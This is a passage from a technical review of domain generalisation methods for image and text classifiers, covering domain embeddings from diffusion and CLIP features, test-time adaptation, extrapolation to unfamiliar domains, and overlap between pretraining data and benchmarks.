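Large pretrained models can also supply domain information without a context set. GUIDE, the clustering method from *What's in a Latent?*, gives a ResNet-50 classifier the cluster centre nearest to each image, and works best when the features for clustering come from a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so they have to represent texture, colour and style as well as objects.

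To compare models, the paper used normalised mutual information to measure how closely the clusters match the true domains. This measure is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the domain and 1 if the two groupings are identical. The accuracies in the table are averages over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

| Model used for clustering | Match with domains on PACS | Average accuracy |
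|---|---|---|
| None (pooled training) | – | 68.7% |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 69.1% |
| MAE | 0.71 | 69.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.55 | 69.7% |
| DiT (diffusion) | 0.85 | 70.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.82 | 71.0% |

More pretraining does not by itself produce a better domain vector, as CLIP's clusters give no gain. CLIP's features do contain information about domains: on Terra Incognita, a simple classifier trained on them identifies the camera location 99.8% of the time. But the clusters barely match the camera locations (0.01), because CLIP's features vary more in other ways.

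Across the five DomainBed image datasets, GUIDE averages 65.9% with Stable Diffusion and 65.6% with DiT, compared with 63.7% for pooled training. GUIDE's scores are somewhat inflated because the number of clusters was chosen by test accuracy, separately for each held-out domain. The paper's best average, 66.3%, also depends on choosing the better diffusion model for each dataset. With the stronger training recipe from *ERM++*, GUIDE's lead over pooled training shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.2 on PACS and from 4.3 to 2.9 on Terra Incognita.

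GUIDE's gain comes from a second network's features for the same image and from how GUIDE processes them. On PACS, attaching the raw diffusion features to the classifier adds 1.3 points, and attaching untransformed cluster centres adds 0.5. GUIDE gains the full 3.3 points only with a regression that maps each diffusion centre to the average ResNet features of the images in its cluster. But supplying those averages directly adds only 0.8 points. A regression that fitted the averages exactly would give the same vectors, so the other 2.5 points must come from the regression's smoothing, from other differences in training, or from chance.

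Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained *DOME*, a general-purpose domain encoder that also needs only one image. It consists of CLIP's encoders and six more transformer layers, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature channel. It learned from 25 domains, including artistic styles and artificial corruptions, using domain labels but no class labels. During training, a memory bank holds one vector per domain, and each new image moves its domain's vector a tenth of the way towards the image's features. Features common to the domain build up, while those specific to single images average out. A penalty pushes most entries of the stored vectors towards zero, and DOME learns to match the resulting sparse vectors.

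At test time, a small adapter converts DOME's output for an image into a scale $g$ and a shift $b$, which change the activations $a$ of a separate image classifier:

$$a' = a\,(1 + g) + b$$

The adapter is not trained on labelled data. It and the classifier's normalisation weights are trained during testing on batches of 64 unlabelled images. The loss is the prediction entropy used in TENT plus a term that favours varied predictions across the batch. DOME itself needs one image, but the complete method adapts on the whole stream of test images.

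With a ViT-B classifier, the two entropy losses alone raise accuracy on ImageNet-R from 59.2% to 62.9%, and adding DOME raises it to 68.7%. On a collection of sketches, the corresponding accuracies are 44.9%, 49.9% and 53.9%. DOME therefore appears to add 5.8 and 4.0 points, but it also adds many trainable weights. The complete method updates 21.5 million, compared with about 40,000 for TENT.

As a control, Xu and colleagues replaced DOME's output with the average CLIP features of the test domain. On ImageNet-R, with adaptation on the full test set before scoring, this lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 52.8%, so the extra weights alone do not produce the gain. However, the control gives every image in a domain the same vector, while DOME gives each image its own, so DOME's advantage may come partly from information about the individual image rather than its domain.

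DOME also helps less when combined with other adaptation methods. On ImageNet-R it adds 0.9 points to TENT, 1.8 to SAR, 1.6 to CoTTA and 0.3 to DeYO, which already scores 68.7% alone. On ImageNet-C, a test of corrupted photographs, DOME's 66.7% is only 0.3 points above DeYO, even though DOME's training included corruptions of the same kind. However, the complete method improved ViT-B by 4 to 21 points on each of the ten ImageNet-R styles absent from DOME's training. The gain was 1.1 points for a classifier fine-tuned on DomainNet's photographs and tested on its infographics.

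*COLA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler summary, the average CLIP features of a batch. A small module processes this average and adds the result to the features of each image. This raises the accuracy of ViT-B/16 CLIP from 96.1% to 98.0% on PACS and from 82.6% to 85.1% on Office-Home. But the module is trained on CLIP's own predictions for the full unlabelled test set, so these gains reflect both the use of the average and adaptation to the dataset's classes.

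### Smaller gains with stronger models

DOME's advantage over averaged CLIP features falls from 15.5 points with a ViT-B/16 classifier to 4.6 with the base version of DINOv2 and 0.6 with the large version. A model with better features may benefit less from a domain vector, or may have fewer errors left to correct.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether domain information helps on PACS. One classifier should suit every style in this dataset, and their theory predicts that gains from domain information disappear as models become more flexible. They represented each domain with a short description, such as "a pencil sketch", rather than with unlabelled samples. A small language model converted the description into a vector, which they joined to the features of a frozen image encoder. They then trained a linear classifier on the result. The table gives average accuracy (%) without and with the description.

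| Encoder family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 → 95.4 | 96.7 → 96.8 | 98.6 → 98.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 → 89.0 | 93.8 → 94.1 | 96.1 → 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 91.3 → 94.0 | 95.4 → 96.2 |

In each family, the largest model gains the least. Gains shrink steadily as models get larger, except in the DINOv3 family, where the middle model gains the most of all nine models. Nearly all of its gain comes from one test domain, photographs, where accuracy rises from 79.6% to 90.8%.

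Part of the decline occurs because larger models make fewer errors for the description to correct. In the DINOv3 family, the description removes about 20% of the smallest model's errors and 17% of the largest model's, a much smaller difference than in percentage points. For DINOv2, the shares are 11% and 7%. CLIP's largest model misclassifies only 1.4% of the images, so PACS is a poor test of whether domain information would help it on a harder task.

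In a linear classifier, a description only shifts each class's score, but it can change what the classifier learns from the images. If horses are more common among the sketches than among the photographs, the descriptions can account for that difference during training, so the weights on the image features don't have to account for it. The results on PACS do not separate this effect from a useful adjustment in the new domain.

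Zhu and colleagues used unlabelled samples in an experiment with Amazon reviews, where the domains are reviewers and the task is to predict star ratings. Reviewers use the stars differently, so information about the reviewer should help even a flexible model. They fine-tuned a language model on 1,252 reviewers and tested it on 1,334 new ones. Adding 20 of a reviewer's other reviews to the input raised average accuracy from 72.2% (with an error of 1.1 points) to 73.4%.

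They also tried a standard domain embedding, the average of a frozen language model's features over a reviewer's texts. With one language model, the embedding added 1.1 points to a linear classifier but only 0.2 to a small neural network. With another, it added 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. These gains are about as small as those on PACS, even though the right rating for a text depends on who wrote it. A reviewer's other texts may not reveal much about how generously that person rates.

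### Comparisons with invariant-feature methods

The two papers on domain prompts do not show whether a prompt works better than invariant features, because their results for CORAL and IRM come from older convolutional networks, not CLIP. The choice of network can reverse the ranking. On iWildCam, CORAL scores 32.8 with a convolutional network, while VDPG scores 30.1 with ViT-B/16 and 46.5 with ViT-L/14. A fair test would apply the CORAL penalty to L2C's side network and train it with and without the prompt.

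Both papers include baselines that use CLIP without information about the test domain, but these are not invariant-feature methods. MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained model during fine-tuning, averages 54.0% on DomainNet with ViT-B/16, less than zero-shot CLIP. FLYP fine-tunes CLIP with its original objective of matching images to text. With ViT-L/14, it scores 41.9 on iWildCam, below both prompt methods, but averages 63.3% on FMoW, above VDPG (61.9%) and L2C (61.4%). A fixed model can therefore have higher average accuracy than the prompt methods when its fine-tuning preserves what CLIP has learned.

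Xu and colleagues compare DOME only with other forms of test-time adaptation. *What's in a Latent?* compares GUIDE with CORAL, MMD and DANN on a ResNet-50 classifier. CORAL averages 64.5%, 1.4 points below GUIDE with Stable Diffusion, but it is ahead on VLCS and, by 0.1 points, on Office-Home. The comparison favours GUIDE, however, because only GUIDE has access to a diffusion model's features and because its number of clusters was chosen using test accuracy.

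The most direct comparison on one backbone uses written descriptions of the domains. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict how each of several hundred annotators would rate the sentiment of a sentence. Pooled training reached 49.1%, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%, while a model that also received the annotator's demographic profile reached 90.5%. Invariant features cannot help here because annotators often disagree about the same sentence. The profile has a dozen fields, including age, income and politics, which may be enough to identify one person. If some test annotators also rated sentences in the training set, the model could recognise them, and part of the gain would not carry over to new people.

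## Test domains far from the training data

A domain embedding can describe a new domain accurately and still lead to wrong predictions, because the classifier has only learned how to respond to embeddings like those of its training domains. Suppose that the scanners in three hospitals produce images with an average brightness of 1, 2 and 3, and that a spot is abnormal if it is more than twice as bright as the average. If $m$ is the average brightness, a network might compute its threshold as

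$$2m + w\max(0,\, m - 3).$$

The second term is zero in all three hospitals, so training never adjusts $w$. In a fourth hospital, $m$ is 8 and the correct threshold is 16. If $w$ happens to be −1, the network uses a threshold of 11 and wrongly flags every spot between 11 and 16. More scans from this hospital would not help, because they would only confirm that $m$ is 8.

Müller and colleagues point out that every domain generalisation method has to extrapolate when the test domain is very unlike the training domains, and can then fail without warning. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for distant domains avoids this problem only by assuming that classes are normally distributed and context is unlimited.

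### Bike rentals in an unseen season

Müller and colleagues tested extrapolation on records from a bike-sharing system in 2011 and 2012. The models predict how many bikes people rent in a given hour from information such as the weather. Each season is a domain, and the models were trained on every season except winter. The table gives the mean squared error, with standard deviations over five splits of the data. The last column shows how well each model's features distinguish winter from the other seasons.

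| Model | Error in known seasons | Error in winter | Detection of winter (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 2.21 ± 0.11 | 6.08 ± 0.13 | 58.2% |
| With context | 2.09 ± 0.12 | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 100% |

Context lowered the error by about 5% in the known seasons and 6% in winter, but both differences are about as large as the variation between splits. With or without context, the error was about 2.7 times as high in winter as in the known seasons. The models predict the square root of the number of rentals, so for an hour with 100 rentals, a model with context and a typical error would predict about 73 or 131 in a known season and 58 or 153 in winter.

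The embedding nevertheless distinguished winter perfectly from the known seasons. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen winter case gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen case from a known season, so 50% is chance. Features of a single hour barely exceed chance because many winter hours have weather that also occurs in other seasons, whereas a set of hours shows the overall pattern. The context model therefore received a clear signal that the season was new, but it had not learned from three training seasons how to adjust its predictions.

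Both models also did worse in each of the other seasons when it was held out, and the context embedding again detected the new season reliably.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a domain is

The novelty score is the distance from the new context embedding to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings of training contexts. Müller and colleagues used five neighbours for the Colored MNIST experiment described below. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for validation data from the training domains. Any context with a higher score is classed as coming from a new domain, so about 5% of contexts from known domains are wrongly classed as new.

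This requires many embeddings from each training domain. Müller and colleagues have them because their training procedure draws a new context set for every labelled example. DA-ERM computes only one prototype per domain, so it would first have to recompute each prototype many times, from different samples, to measure how much it normally varies.

A high score shows that a domain is unfamiliar, but the predictions may still be right. In the scanner example, a network with $w = 0$ would be right at any brightness, but the score would still trigger an alarm at $m = 8$. A low score also doesn't rule out other kinds of failure, such as TENT's collapse on Tiny ImageNet-C.

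### Falling back on an invariant model

The score can be used to choose between two models. Müller and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label well in the training domains but is wrong 90% of the time in the new one. Their system uses an ordinary model that relies on colour if the context looks familiar, and otherwise switches to an invariant model that uses only the digit's shape.

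| Model | Accuracy in known domains | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on the context embedding | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a single image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Choosing between the models by the context embedding gives almost the accuracy of the better model in both known and new domains. A 5% false-alarm rate would explain the small loss in known domains, since $0.95 \times 84.6 + 0.05 \times 72.8 \approx 84.0$. Choosing by a single image fails in the new domain, where an accuracy of 14.0% implies that the system switched models for only about 6% of images, hardly more often than in the known domains.

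Colour and shape agree in 30% of images in the new domain, compared with 65% or 70% in the known domains. A single image is not enough to identify the new domain, because colour and shape also disagree in about a third of images from the known domains. The experiment used contexts of 1,024 images, far more than "a few", which is enough to estimate the rate of agreement with a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points. Such a sharp reversal should be detectable with fewer images. With 50, the typical error would be about 6.5 points, still small compared with the drop from 65% to 30%.

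The main limitation is that Müller and colleagues assumed an invariant model was already available. They trained theirs on a version of the data in which colour had no relation to the label. Someone who can produce such data already knows that colour is misleading. They suggest that the invariant model could be trained with IRM instead, but learning one from the original domains is much harder, judging by the low scores on Colored MNIST in DomainBed.

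A model that falls back on shape also gives up the higher accuracy it could reach by inverting its colour rule. Simple extrapolation would work in this case. If $a$ is the rate at which colour and shape agree, the reliability of colour is $2a - 0.5$ in both training domains, and the same formula correctly gives 10% for the new domain.

However, the unlabelled images do not prove that colour is the cue that changed. Colour and shape would also agree 30% of the time if colour were still right in 90% of cases and shape in only 25%. Inverting the colour rule would then give 10% accuracy, and switching to the shape model 25%. Switching to the shape model is safe only if the supposedly invariant relation between shape and label holds in the new domain.

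### Overlap between pretraining data and benchmarks

How unfamiliar a test domain is to a model such as CLIP depends on the model's pretraining data as well as the domain's distance from the labelled training domains. DomainNet's sketches may be absent from fine-tuning, but CLIP's pretraining data come from the web, where sketches are common.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They removed duplicates from LAION-400M, a public dataset for training CLIP models, which left about 200 million captioned images. They then labelled 19,000 of these by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At a strict threshold, the classifiers identified at least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, as renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.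 A looser threshold gave 13.9% for the collection and 1.2% for ImageNet.

CLIP trained from scratch on 57 million natural images did markedly worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the usual mixture. This suggests that much of CLIP's accuracy on unusual styles comes from training on those styles.

Removing copies of the test images from the training data does not remove the test domain. An earlier study removed training images very similar to those in several test sets, and CLIP still performed well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. A model can therefore have trained on none of the sketches in a test set but on millions of others.

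At least 5% of the images in DomainNet's photographs, clip art, paintings and infographics also belong to the opposite type, such as natural images among the paintings. Accuracy on a held-out style therefore partly measures performance on familiar images.

DomainNet is therefore a weak test of adaptation to new domains for methods that build a domain prompt from 16 images, such as VDPG and L2C. The frozen model may already handle the style well, leaving less for the prompt to correct.

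### Fine-tuned CLIP on less familiar data

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, also argue that web-scale pretraining has probably covered most existing benchmarks. To find harder tests, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 datasets. They gave each dataset a distance score, which averages how unlike ImageNet its images are and how much higher CLIP scores its class names than ImageNet's.

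CLIP-DCA is designed to let CLIP's image encoder keep information about an image's domain while the classifier learns not to rely on it. It adds a second output layer to the encoder and trains that layer's output to match descriptions of image styles, using 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. A further loss reduces the correlation between this output and the one used for classification. The method needs no context set.

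The table shows accuracy (%) on four of the datasets and the average over all 33. Of the trained methods, CoOp changes CLIP the least.

| Dataset | Distance score | Zero-shot CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | DANN | CoOp | CLIP-DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 43.9 | 59.7 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| PACS sketches | 63.7 | 83.3 | 75.9 | 58.7 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| Car models | 87.5 | 52.2 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 55.7 | 40.6 |
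| Flower species | 90.3 | 60.1 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 64.9 | 53.2 |
| All 33 | – | 51.1 | 47.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 | 55.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning harms performance most on the datasets with the highest scores, where CLIP-DCA also performs worse than zero-shot CLIP. Using DANN to remove domain information from the whole encoder is no better on average than ordinary fine-tuning, and loses a further 17 points on sketches.

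These results are weaker evidence about new domains than the scores suggest. The most "distant" datasets are ordinary photographs of flowers, cars and food with new classes, whereas in domain generalisation the classes stay the same. Camelyon17's images of lymph-node tissue score only 40.0, which makes them closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-R's drawings and toys of ImageNet objects. The combined score correlates at −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, but the image measure alone correlates at only −0.10, so the trend depends mostly on the class names. The score also measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's much larger pretraining data.

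To address that second problem, Son and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget some domains. They trained its image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's quick drawings fell from 12.1% to 0.3%, which is chance level for 345 classes. On PACS sketches, which this training did not include, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 30.0%.

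Fine-tuning the resulting model on ImageNet raised its accuracy on PACS sketches back to 71.1%. ImageNet contains very few sketches, so the earlier procedure probably suppressed CLIP's knowledge of them without erasing it. This makes the model an imperfect substitute for one that never trained on sketches.

Starting from this model, CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.5% for DANN. All three used the same extra captioned images, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the table, where only CLIP-DCA had them. But CLIP-DCA also trained on its generated images, whose styles include charcoal sketches and line drawings, so sketches were no longer an unseen domain for it.

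Recognising the style was not enough by itself. Training the new output layer on style descriptions, without the loss that separates style from classification, gave 49.1%, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. None of these methods uses a set of unlabelled test images, so the experiment does not show whether a domain embedding would help. Running VDPG or L2C on the same model would test this more directly.

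### The hardest styles in DomainNet

Accuracy on individual styles depends heavily on pretraining. Quick drawings and infographics are the two hardest styles for most methods. The table gives the accuracy (%) that Chi and colleagues report for each style when it is the held-out domain.

| Method | Network | Uses other test images? | Quick drawings | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Convolutional | No | 12.2 | 18.8 |
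| CORAL | Convolutional | No | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| MTL | Convolutional | Yes | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| ARM | Convolutional | Yes | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | ViT-B/16 | No | 14.5 | 48.2 |
| Pooled training | ViT-B/16 | No | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| VDPG | ViT-B/16 | Yes | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| L2C | ViT-B/16 | Yes | 17.3 | 52.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | ViT-L/14 | No | 21.8 | 54.0 |
| VDPG | ViT-L/14 | Yes | 22.7 | 54.9 |
| L2C | ViT-L/14 | Yes | 24.0 | 58.7 |

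Unlabelled samples provide no clear advantage on quick drawings. With convolutional networks, MTL scores about the same as pooled training, and ARM scores almost three points lower. With ViT-B/16, both prompt methods score about a point less than pooled training of the whole model, which uses no information about the new style. That difference is close to the baseline's error of 0.9 points.

On infographics, the prompt methods score 27 to 30 points higher than pooled training, mainly because pooled training cuts zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by more than half. On quick drawings, where zero-shot CLIP is much less accurate, pooled training raises accuracy by four points.

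### Whether distant domains are realistic targets

Dubey and colleagues would not see poor results on such styles as a serious objection. They consider it impractical to train a model on sketches and use it on photographs when photographs are easier to collect.

This is a good argument against judging methods mainly by their accuracy on PACS or DomainNet. It is less convincing when the user does not know the target domain in advance or cannot easily get labels. A hospital may replace a scanner without telling the company that supplies its diagnostic software, and only a specialist can label the new scans. More realistic domains can also be difficult. On Geo-YFCC, DA-ERM closed only a small part of the gap between known and new countries.

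Novelty detection can show when new labels are needed, which makes it easier to follow the advice to collect data from the target domain. In the bike-rental example, a high novelty score at the start of winter would be a reason for the operator to stop relying on the old model. The operator could then retrain it within weeks, because the rental counts are the labels. The hospital would have to wait for a specialist to label enough scans, and would need a fallback model or human diagnosis until then.
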